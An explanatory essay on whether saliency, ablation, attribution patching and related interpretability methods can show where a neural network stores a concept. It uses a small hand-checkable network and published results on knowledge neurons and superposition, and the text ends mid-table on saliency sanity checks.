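# Can saliency, ablation and patching show where a model stores a concept?

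## What it means to say that a model stores a concept at a site

Knowledge localization is the attempt to find out which parts of a trained neural network hold a given fact, concept or behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by examining its internal computations. A typical claim is that a model stores the capital of France in its middle layers, or that a few dozen neurons hold the concept of refusing a request. A *site* is the set of components named in a claim like this, such as a layer, a group of neurons or a set of weights. Researchers support these claims with several kinds of experiment, and the phrase "stored here" causes problems because it is loose enough to cover the results of all of them.

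Safety researchers want to know where a model stores knowledge so that they can act on it selectively. For example, a developer may want a model to know ordinary biology but have no usable knowledge of how to make a biological weapon. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and they list verifying absence among the tasks that most need a look inside the model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that if different skills occupied different neurons, a developer could turn a broad model into a narrow, safer one by deleting the neurons for unwanted skills. Intervening at the wrong place can be worse than failing outright, because it can suppress the knowledge but leave it in the weights for someone else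 to recover.

### Weights, activations and the transformer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets these weights, and they then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Any information a model has before it receives a prompt must be in its weights, because nothing else persists from one prompt to the next. But that information can affect the output only through activations. The question of where a model stores a concept can therefore be answered by pointing to weights or to activations.

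Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back on. If h is the vector after a given number of layers, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

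h_new = h_old + attention(h_old) + MLP(h_old + attention(h_old)).

After the last layer, a token's vector equals its original vector plus everything that every block has added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It can carry a concept from one layer to another, but the model cannot store a concept there because the stream has no weights of its own.

An attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes each head as two units. One set of weights determines which earlier positions the head draws on, and another determines what it copies from them. In the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a head at the last word might copy information from the position of "Tower".

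An MLP block works on each position separately. Each of its neurons has two weight vectors, a key k and a value v. The neuron's activation is s = σ(k · h), where h is the residual stream at that position and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The block sums s times v over all its neurons and adds the result to the stream. (Many recent models use a variant with one more weight matrix.) This works much like a memory, in which the key matches a pattern and the value supplies what goes with it, so much of the search for stored facts has focused on MLP neurons. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each.

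A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when some quantity changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, the gradient is 2. Training algorithms use gradients to adjust the weights. A computer can calculate the gradients for every component of a network almost at once, so interpretability researchers also use them to quickly estimate which components matter.

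### A network small enough to check by hand

Disputes about location are easier to follow on a network where nobody can dispute the answer. Take an input x that is either 0 or 1, three hidden units, and one output:

a = x, b = x, c = 0 · x

y = min(1, a + b + c)

The incoming weights of units a, b and c are 1, 1 and 0. When x is 1, a and b are both 1, and the cap reduces their sum from 2 to 1, so y is 1. When x is 0, all three units and y are 0, so y equals x in both cases. The incoming weights of a and b store the concept x, in the sense that they supply it to the rest of the network. Unit c carries no information about x.

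The duplication is deliberate, because transformers usually have more capacity than a task requires and, as Barez and colleagues observe, can represent and process the same information redundantly across many components. If a method gives misleading results with two redundant units, there is some reason to doubt its results with several thousand.

### Four claims under one phrase

"The model stores x at this site" can mean at least four things: that x can be read there, that the site carries x, that the site's weights store x, or that one can edit x from there. Each of these can be false while the others are true.

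In the weakest sense, readability, a model stores a concept at a site if someone who saw only the site's activations could tell whether the concept is present. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the activations and then test on new inputs. In the small network, a and b are each readable because each equals x. Unit c is always 0, so no probe can learn anything from it. If a probe does no better than chance on new inputs, that refutes readability only for that kind of probe, since a linear probe may miss what a more flexible one would find. But a very flexible probe may itself compute the concept from other information passing through the site.

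A site is a *carrier* if its activations hold the concept on a given input and pass it on to later computation that uses it. This claims more than that the concept is readable there, since readable information may have no effect on anything afterwards. One way to test the claim is to change the site's value to what it would have been without the concept and see whether the output changes. An unchanged output is not enough to refute the claim, because another site may substitute for the one changed. For example, if a is set to 0 when x is 1, y stays at 1 because b still contributes enough to the sum, even though a carried x. To refute the claim, one has to show that swapping the site's value makes no difference even after disabling the possible substitutes. With b held at 0, swapping a's value flips y. Swapping c's value never changes y, since c has the same value for both inputs.

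A *storage site* is a set of weights whose learned values supply the concept to the model. A carrier need not be a storage site, since an attention head can copy "Paris" from one position to another without any information about Paris in its own weights. To refute a storage claim, one would reset the weights to the values they would have had if the model had never learned the concept, then look for any change in the output or in the activations that track the concept. If nothing changes, the weights did not supply the concept. In the example, c's weight is already 0, so resetting it changes nothing. Setting a's weight to 0 leaves y unchanged but makes a go blank, so that weight had an effect. A positive result does not establish storage, however, because resetting a head that only transports a concept also blanks everything downstream of it. And in a real model, nobody knows what the weights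 would have been without the concept. Storage is therefore the hardest of the four claims to test, and researchers have even planted knowledge in known weights to create a case where the answer is certain.

An *edit site* is the set of weights or activations that an intervention changes, whether or not the concept was ever stored there. Suppose someone sets the incoming weight of c to −2. When x is 1, the sum is now 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so y is 0. When x is 0, y is still 0, so the output no longer responds to x. But a and b are unchanged, x can still be read from either, and restoring that one weight restores the behaviour. Someone who looked only at the output might miss this and report that the edit had removed the concept, and that c must have stored it. A site is not editable if even the best change one can make there, within a stated limit on size and side effects, does not shift the behaviour.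 Often people mean something stronger, that the site is an especially good place to edit. The test for this is a matched random control, which applies the same intervention, with the same budget and optimization, to randomly chosen sites of the same size. The stronger claim holds only if the edit works better at the chosen site than at the random ones.

A coarser, three-way division has been in use since August 2026. *Representational* localization means that one can reliably recover the knowledge from a restricted set of units. *Causal* localization means that intervening on a restricted set changes the behaviour in a specified way. *Editable* localization means that an update confined to a restricted region of the model's own parameters changes the knowledge and leaves unrelated behaviour largely unchanged. These correspond roughly to readable, carried and editable, except that causal localization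 requires less than carrying does. For example, forcing c to 1 while x is 0 changes y to 1, even though the network never uses c for anything.

The larger difference is that the three-way division leaves out storage. This omission is understandable because storage is hard to test, whereas a successful edit is enough to establish editability. But a developer who announces that a model no longer contains dangerous knowledge is making a claim about storage, and without that category, people are left to support the claim with evidence for one of the other three.

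### Necessity, sufficiency and uniqueness

Experiments on carriers usually aim to show that a site is necessary, or that it is sufficient. In the definitions that Barez and colleagues give, a site is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that site is active. Researchers test necessity by ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero or some other uninformative value. They test sufficiency by activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The small network gives these results (b behaves like a):

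| Site | Is x readable? | y at x = 1, site set to 0 | y at x = 0, site's values copied from the x = 1 run | Incoming weights that stop y from following x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | 1 (no change) | 1 (changed) | −1 |
| a and b together | yes | 0 (changed) | 1 (changed) | 0 and 0 |
| c | no | 1 (no change) | 0 (no change) | −2 |

Unit a is sufficient but not necessary, while the pair is both. A researcher who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that x is nowhere in the network, and one who patched one unit at a time would find it at a and again at b, though neither would have made a measurement error. The last column has an entry in every row, including the row for the unit that carries nothing, so a working edit does not distinguish the storage site from other sites.

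Sufficiency also depends on the rest of the network. When one copies a's value into the other run, the addition and the cap still help produce the output. In a large model, nearly all of the network lies outside the site.

Neither property guarantees that a site is unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, using two hidden layers of three neurons. Many different sub-networks reproduced its behaviour without error. The researchers also started from a candidate algorithm and looked for groups of neurons whose values act like the algorithm's variables when swapped between runs. A single algorithm matched several different groups perfectly. Networks this small, with one task to learn, may not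 be representative of larger ones, but they do show that a site can pass every standard test perfectly while other sites pass equally well. Anyone who writes "the" site therefore needs separate evidence that there are no others.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims on a ladder taken from the study of causation. Its rungs are association (does A go along with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (would this particular case have gone differently?). Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. The paper uses refusal as an example. If activations in some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this does not show that the layer computes refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they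 affect the refusal rate under the conditions tested. Calling the site "the refusal mechanism" still goes beyond that evidence. A storage claim seems to sit very high on this ladder, since it concerns what the model would have been like if training had left certain weights alone.

### Relative to which components, inputs and budget

None of the four claims is true or false until we specify the kind of component, the range of inputs, and the maximum size of a site.

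A concept can be scattered at one level of description and concentrated at another. Michaud and colleagues removed MLP neurons from Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter language model from Meta, while trying to keep its ability to predict Python code. They compared removing the neurons with the lowest attribution scores (a gradient-based estimate of how much each neuron matters for Python) with removing neurons at random. After a moderate amount of further training, both versions had recovered to the same level. It seems that the model has no separate set of "Python neurons", or at least none that this score can find. That caveat is needed because the scores agreed only moderately with the effects of actual ablations, and the retraining may have erased an initial difference. The result also covers only neurons, so the model's Python ability might still be concentrated in a few attention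 heads, or in something that is not an architectural part.

The choice of inputs matters just as much. If every test input had x = 1, a and b would never vary, and observation alone could not show that they track x. For a fact in a language model, the inputs are the different ways of asking about it, so an experiment that uses a single wording can, strictly, identify a site only for that wording.

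The limit on a site's size also matters. In the small network, no site is necessary if the limit is one unit, and exactly one is necessary if the limit is two. If the limit is all three units, the claim is true but uninformative, because any concept the network stores is trivially stored in the network as a whole. Size limits are also hard to compare when they count different things. "One layer" of the smallest GPT-2 includes 3,072 MLP neurons, and "one direction" in the residual stream can involve every number in the vector.

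### The case that there is no single site

There are serious reasons to doubt that large models have one site for each concept, and the best known is superposition. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Under the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly.

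In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active often, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

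Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. Switching on one feature therefore produces a false reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the two features across from it. The ReLU removes the negative readings, but the positive ones remain as interference, which is tolerable as long as two features rarely occur together. Each of the two numbers now helps represent four or five of the features, so deleting either one damages nearly every feature, and no single number is the site of any one feature. Packing gets much better in higher dimensions because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

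All this is certain only for the toy networks. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own.

Storage can also spread simply because ordinary training doesn't reward keeping a skill in one place. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of artificial tasks, then deleted neurons to keep one task and remove another. Often, even after they had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted task, brief retraining brought back some of the unwanted skill. How entangled the two tasks were varied a lot with the random starting point, and in some networks they could be separated cleanly. The team then retrained the networks using only examples of the wanted task,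 with a penalty that pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero. After that, the unwanted skill did not return at any level of pruning. This evidence suggests that whether a skill has a compact site depends partly on chance in training and partly on how a developer trains the network.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge for facts in real language models in *Knowledge Localization*. They dispute the thesis that a fact resides in a few MLP neurons, its "knowledge neurons". If it did, different wordings of one question should lead to the same neurons. They took 27,610 facts, each with several wordings, and located the neurons for each wording separately. They then gave each fact a consistency score, which is the number of neurons found for more than one wording divided by the number found for any. Two wordings with ten neurons each and one in common would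 score 1/19, about 0.05. They called a fact inconsistent if it scored below 0.1, and repeated the procedure with three localization methods. In Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters, 77% of the facts were inconsistent under all three methods. The figure was 55% for Llama 2 7B and 42% for GPT-2. A cutoff derived from the data instead of fixed in advance gave 70% for Llama 3.

Low overlap could just mean that the localization methods are noisy. Agreement among the three methods is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because all three are versions of one gradient-based technique. Better evidence comes from experiments in which Chen and colleagues erased neurons by setting their weights to zero. In Llama 3, erasing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact scored 0.34 for success on that wording and 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts the two scores were 0.28 and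 0.30. So the neurons mattered, at least some of the time, to the wording used to find them, and for inconsistent facts they mattered to hardly any other. Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40. But the score for leaving unrelated questions intact fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 105%. Those neurons evidently affected more than the fact being erased.

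A similar drift appears with whole layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring where models keep facts, applied causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, then restores the clean activations one place at a time to see which restoration brings the answer back. It placed "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The results tended to fall in the same broad region, so they could support a claim about a band of layers but not one about layer 16 specifically.

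It is less clear what this shows about storage. Causal tracing concerns activations, and a route that changes with the wording could still start from a single set of weights. The erasure results are stronger evidence because they came from changing weights, and they make it hard to believe that the neurons for one wording were the only source of an inconsistent fact. They do not show whether the model holds several copies of the fact or stores it mainly somewhere the three methods did not cover.

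A good reply to this argument is that "spread over many neurons" may describe the neurons more than the concept. In the pentagon, each feature is spread across both numbers but is also exactly one direction. We can likewise describe the small network's first two units by their sum s = a + b and their difference d = a − b. Then s is 2x, d is always 0, and y = min(1, s + c). Ablating s alone abolishes the response to x, and patching s alone restores it. So s is a site of size one, and the only one of s, d and c that is both necessary and sufficient. The change of coordinates has removed the redundancy without changing the network.

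Researchers have found directions of this kind in language models, including one in the residual stream that can be used to increase or decrease refusal. They also train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a model's activations using a few features at a time from a large dictionary. They hope these features will match single concepts better than neurons do.

The reply is persuasive up to a point, but it needs a limit on what counts as a component. If any function of the activations may count as one, then whatever function predicts the concept is always a site of size one, and localization becomes true by definition. To avoid this, researchers have to settle the permitted descriptions in advance and test the result on new inputs. The site may also not be unique. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which steers refusal may be one of several structures that represent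 it, and they cite a fair number of concepts that do not seem to lie along single directions. Finally, a concept can be carried by one component without being stored in one place. Rewriting a and b as s puts the concept in one coordinate but does not change the weights, and stopping the network from supplying x still requires changing two of them.

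## What gradient and attribution scores measure

A large model has too many components to test one at a time, so the search for where a concept is stored usually starts with attribution scores, which estimate how much each component contributed to an output. Most of these scores come from gradients, which take only one backward pass (a calculation that runs from the output back to the input). Zhang and colleagues' survey classes gradient methods as "localizing", which it defines as identifying the causal components responsible for a behaviour, but a gradient measures something narrower.

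### Three formulas

Let y be an output, such as the probability a model gives to "Paris", and let z be one component's activation on some input. The plain gradient score is

G = ∂y/∂z,

the slope of y at the current value of z. The slope takes no account of how active the component is, so researchers often multiply the two:

gradient times activation = z · ∂y/∂z.

If the slope stayed the same all the way down to zero, this product would be exactly what y loses when one sets z to 0. In a neural network the slope usually changes along the way, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by averaging it. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline z′, a set of values that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. All the values move together in a straight line from the baseline to where they are on the real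 input, and the score of the i-th one is

IG_i = (z_i − z′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂z_i dα,

where α is the fraction of the line covered so far and the gradient is the one at that point. In practice a computer averages the gradient over some 20 to 300 points. The scores add up to the difference between y on the real input and y at the baseline, a property called completeness.

These formulas work for any quantity that the output depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues used them to score inputs. A saliency map also scores inputs, and displays the scores over an image or a sentence. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version, in which a pixel's score is the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels. Such a map might show that a classifier relied on the snow behind a husky, but it doesn't identify any part of the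 network. Only scores for internal components can do that, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends integrated gradients to internal neurons.

### The scores on the small network

In the small network, a and b equal x, c is always 0, and y = min(1, a + b + c). These are the scores:

| Score | Unit a (b is the same) | Unit c |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at x = 1 | 0 | 0 |
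| Gradient at x = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation, at either input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients at x = 1, all baselines 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

When x is 1, the three units sum to 2, well above the cap, so the output is saturated and a small change in any unit doesn't change y. When x is 0, the sum is below the cap and a small increase in any unit raises y equally, whether or not the network ever produces such an increase. Multiplying the gradient by the activation doesn't help, because the product is 0 in both cases: the gradient is 0 when x is 1, and the activation is 0 when x is 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses almost the same network to make this point, and notes that changing one input at a time also fails on it.

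Integrated gradients do better. At fraction α along the line, a and b both equal α and c is still 0, so the sum is 2α. The slope is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Units a and b each moved by 1, so they each score 0.5, and c scores 0 because it didn't move. The scores add up to 1, which is how much y changed.

This matches what we know about the network, but it depends on our choice of path and baseline. If we change the path by raising a all the way before raising b, a scores 1 and b scores 0, and the total is still 1. The usual argument for the straight line is that units with identical roles should get identical scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof of the method's uniqueness fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance. If we kept the baseline at 0 for a and b but set it to −1 for c, all three units would score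 2/3, even though c is always 0 when the network runs.

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change at a site. Unit c's gradient of 1 at x = 0 is correct, because increasing c would change y. This gradient is evidence that c could be an edit site, but it doesn't show that c carries or stores x.

Gradients with respect to weights can also fail to show where a network stores a concept. Write a = w · x, where w is the incoming weight. The gradient of y with respect to w is then x · ∂y/∂a. This product is 0 at x = 1 because ∂y/∂a is 0 there, and it is 0 at x = 0 because x is 0. The weights that store x therefore have a gradient of 0 on every input the network can receive.

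### Knowledge neurons

The best-known use of these scores to find stored facts is by Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, a language model from Google that fills in blanks, in a version with 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons each. Their data covered 27,738 facts, with between eight and nine wordings per relation on average. For each wording, they scored every MLP neuron at the position of the blank. If z is the neuron's activation and P(z) is the probability of the right answer, the score is

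z · ∫₀¹ P′(αz) dα = P(z) − P(0).

The equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus because the published formula scales one neuron while holding its neighbours fixed. The score is therefore the probability lost by setting that neuron to zero, apart from a small error from approximating the integral in 20 steps. In the small network, where a and b are redundant, the sum never falls below the cap when a alone is scaled from 0 to 1 and b stays at 1, so a scores 0, and so does b. Scaling them together gave 0.5 each. Two methods called integrated gradients can therefore differ on whether a neuron matters at all.

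Dai and colleagues then kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score for a wording, and of these only the ones that recurred in at least 70% of the wordings. They moved the 70% cutoff up or down until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. Because they chose this range in advance, the resulting average of 4.13 is not evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts.

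Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same changes to a similar number of neurons chosen only for being highly active lowered it by about 1.5% and 1.3%. This shows that the score picks out neurons with unusual influence, but it is not an independent test, because the score already measured the effect of zeroing each neuron. Dai and colleagues got better evidence from sentences they collected from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, and about 0.02 on sentences chosen only for containing the subject. This suggests that the neurons' activations carry some information about the fact, but it doesn't show whether the neurons supply the fact or respond to computation in earlier layers.

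Later research has often inferred storage from influence in the same way. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that zeroing the parameters of ten neurons in Llama-7B, out of about 352,000, cut the probability of the correct answer from 21.5% to 9.2%, and concludes that several neurons were storing important information. The effect is large for so few neurons, but zeroing neurons that only relayed the answer from earlier weights could produce it too.

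Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the search on grammar instead of facts. They took sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, and looked for the neurons behind BERT's choice of word. The search found one neuron for singular and another for plural. It found the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of nouns paired with "this" and 75% with "that". By the usual measures, these grammatical patterns were as localized as facts, and their neurons were in the same top layers.

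Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words like "several" that weren't used to find the neuron. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", a word that is grammatical with singular nouns but more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons track which words tend to occur together and hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The probability shifts rarely changed which word BERT preferred. It still favored the grammatical word in at least 94.8% of cases, down from 100%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which this kind of edit produced the intended new answer between 1.7% and 48% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

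The grammar result undermines the argument that neurons must hold facts because a procedure for finding facts returned them. It doesn't by itself refute knowledge neurons, since BERT has learned grammar and could well have learned it in a few neurons, which the search could then correctly find. Randomization tests, which run a method on a network with nothing to find, are closer to a case where the search should find nothing. The small number of changed predictions also makes it hard to maintain that two neurons were the model's only source for the singular–plural distinction.

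### Attribution patching and its corrections

Attribution patching is a cheap estimate of activation patching, which needs a separate run for every component it copies from one prompt to another. For a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, that would mean 2.7 billion runs to cover the MLP neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, using

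estimated effect = (z_other − z) · ∂y/∂z,

where z_other is the activation from the other prompt.

Multiplying the gradient by the difference in activation between the two runs corrects the misleading score for unit c. If we start from the x = 0 run and patch in values from x = 1, the estimated effect is 1 for a and 0 for c, and both are exactly right. If we start from x = 1, the estimate for a is 0, which is also right, because b makes up for the loss of a. But the estimate is wrong for the combined coordinate s = a + b, which was both necessary and sufficient. Patching s from 2 to 0 lowers y by 1, but the gradient at s = 2 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0.

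Attribution patching can miss important components in real models too, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two common causes. The first is saturation, especially in attention heads. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, a tiny change makes almost no difference, though a full patch might redirect the head completely. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after. The second is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by just 5%, the estimate is 0.0025, twenty times too small. To catch such cases, they repeat the calculation once per layer with that layer's gradient switched off, then average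 the absolute results.

The gradient can also be zero because of how researchers measure the output. Some measure the distance between the patched output and the model's original output. That distance is at its minimum, zero, in the unpatched run, so its gradient there is zero for every activation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) avoids this by averaging gradients over blends of the two prompts, as integrated gradients does. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses this variant to choose where in a model to edit knowledge.

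These repairs leave a good deal of error. According to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, most of it comes from curvature in the rest of the network, and little from the component itself. If δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of y, then

true effect = δ · ∂y/∂z + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms.

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect using only the first term of a Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang add the second term, which takes one more backward pass, or split the change in activation into several steps and correct each one. They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On a task about which of two people a sentence refers to, five-step correction reduced this error in Llama 3.1 8B from 20% to 4%.

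On factual recall, the correction reduced the error from 53% to 49%. Across the five models tested on facts, the corrected error was between 32% and 64%, and integrated gradients did about as well in the three models small enough to run it on. In every model tested on both facts and something else, the uncorrected error was largest for facts. This may be partly because the factual comparisons inserted a random token, which is a cruder change than swapping names. Still, the large error matters because most claims about stored knowledge concern factual recall.

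The error in attribution patching may be concentrated in a few components. In an experiment on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80% of the error to four. The paper's method uses a small number of exact patches to learn how the estimates go wrong, then adjusts the remaining estimates.

### What even exact scores leave open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some questions about a model, certain scores are no better than guessing, even when computed perfectly. The theorem covers every method that is both complete, in the sense above, and linear. A method is linear if, when a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. The methods covered include integrated gradients and the popular method SHAP, which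 averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

The theorem has two conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, with at least part of the baseline outside that neighbourhood. And the range of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input puts no constraint on its behaviour further away, which is normally true of neural networks. Now suppose someone has to decide from the score which of two ways a model behaves near the input. Call the worst-case chances of being right in the two cases the specificity and the sensitivity. Then

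specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

and ignoring the score and flipping a coin already achieves 1.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between. Take three models:

- f(x) = x, which is rising at x = 1.
- f(x) = min(1, 2x), which is flat there.
- f(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x beyond it, which is falling there.

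All three go from 0 to 1, so all three get a score of 1. The score doesn't show whether raising x slightly would help, hurt or do nothing. The plain gradient does, if the change is small enough, so it answers this question better than the more sophisticated method.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst-case theorem matters for trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of several datasets, then used attribution scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Plain gradients could do better on tabular data, but no method they tried beat chance on images. They recommend defining the question and then querying the model repeatedly.

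The theorem is about input features, but it should also apply to internal components if we treat one layer's activations as the inputs to the remaining layers, and if those layers are flexible enough to meet the theorem's conditions. The scores are still meaningful. For a component scaled on its own, the score is by definition the effect of moving that component to its baseline, and it is a mistake to read it as the effect of some other change.

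*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Complete here means that the ranking puts every pair in order. The redundant units a and b are an extreme case because they always agree. Training could just as easily have produced a network that relied mostly on a or one that relied mostly on b, so a ranking that must place one above the other will either change between those networks or be wrong about one of them.

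### From a high score to "stored here"

The inference from a high score to a storage site takes several steps, and most of them fail:

| Step | Does it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The score is close to the true effect of changing the component. | Sometimes | Saturation, cancellation and curvature cause errors, but patching can check any one score. |
| If changing the component changes the output, the model uses it to carry the concept. | No | Forcing c up at x = 0 changes y, though c never carries x. |
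| If the component carries the concept, its weights store it. | No | An attention head can copy "Paris" from elsewhere. |
| Components with low scores do not store the concept. | No | Scored one at a time, a and b both get 0. |
| A site found with one wording is the site of the fact. | Often not | Chen and colleagues found little overlap between wordings for 77% of facts in Llama 3 8B. |

More accurate estimates would better identify which activations carry a concept, but they would not show where the model stores it. Even if exact, all of these scores measure the effect of changing an activation while the weights stay fixed, whereas a claim about storage is about the weights.

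### Scores as a way to choose what to test

Scores are still useful for deciding where to look. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components by estimated effect, then patching them in that order. Patching takes one run per component and rules out those with inflated scores. The ranking is often good. On the name task in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found that the 20 attention heads with the highest attribution-patching scores included 19 of the 20 with the largest true patching effects. The missing head ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by score.

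Missed components are the more serious problem, because nobody patches the components ranked lowest. Zhang and Wang use the size of the curvature term relative to the estimate to flag scores that may be wrong. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, this caught 89% of the scores that were off by more than half, but it required flagging 40% of all components, most of which were fine.

Kramár and colleagues instead patch random groups of the remaining components and compare the groups that include a given component with those that don't. This can reveal redundancy that one-at-a-time tests miss. In the small network at x = 1, suppose each unit has an even chance of joining the group that gets its value from the x = 0 run. When a is in the group, b joins it half the time, so y falls by 0.5 on average. When a is not in the group, y never falls. The comparison therefore identifies a as important. But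 the size of the average drop depends on how often b joins the same group. If each unit joins only one time in a hundred, the drop shrinks to 0.01.

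## Saliency methods on networks with random weights

An attribution score depends on the input and the architecture as well as the trained weights, and sometimes the input and architecture alone produce a convincing explanation. To check for this, researchers run the same method on a network with random weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that some popular methods gave almost the same explanations for trained and random networks.

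### Resetting the weights and shuffling the labels

Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. In their main test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, until no trained weights remained. This took 17 steps in Inception v3. After each step, they recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. They also reset each layer on its own, leaving the others trained, to see which layers each map depended on.

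"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tests the methods on a network trained with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. The new network was trained until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures. It could only do this by memorizing them, and it did no better than chance on new pictures. If a method gives the same map for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the map can't explain how pictures relate to their labels.

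To compare maps, they used Spearman rank correlation, which measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. They calculated it once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values. They also used SSIM, a standard measure of whether two images look alike, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. The weight tests gave these results:

| Method | How it scores the image | Effect of resetting the weights |
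|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the category's score at each pixel | Map changes (pass) |
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer's outputs, weighted by their average gradients | Map changes (pass) |
| Gradient times input; integrated gradients | As defined for activations, but applied to pixels | Outlines remain, signs change (mixed) |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, but with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Almost no change (fail) |
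| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change (fail) |

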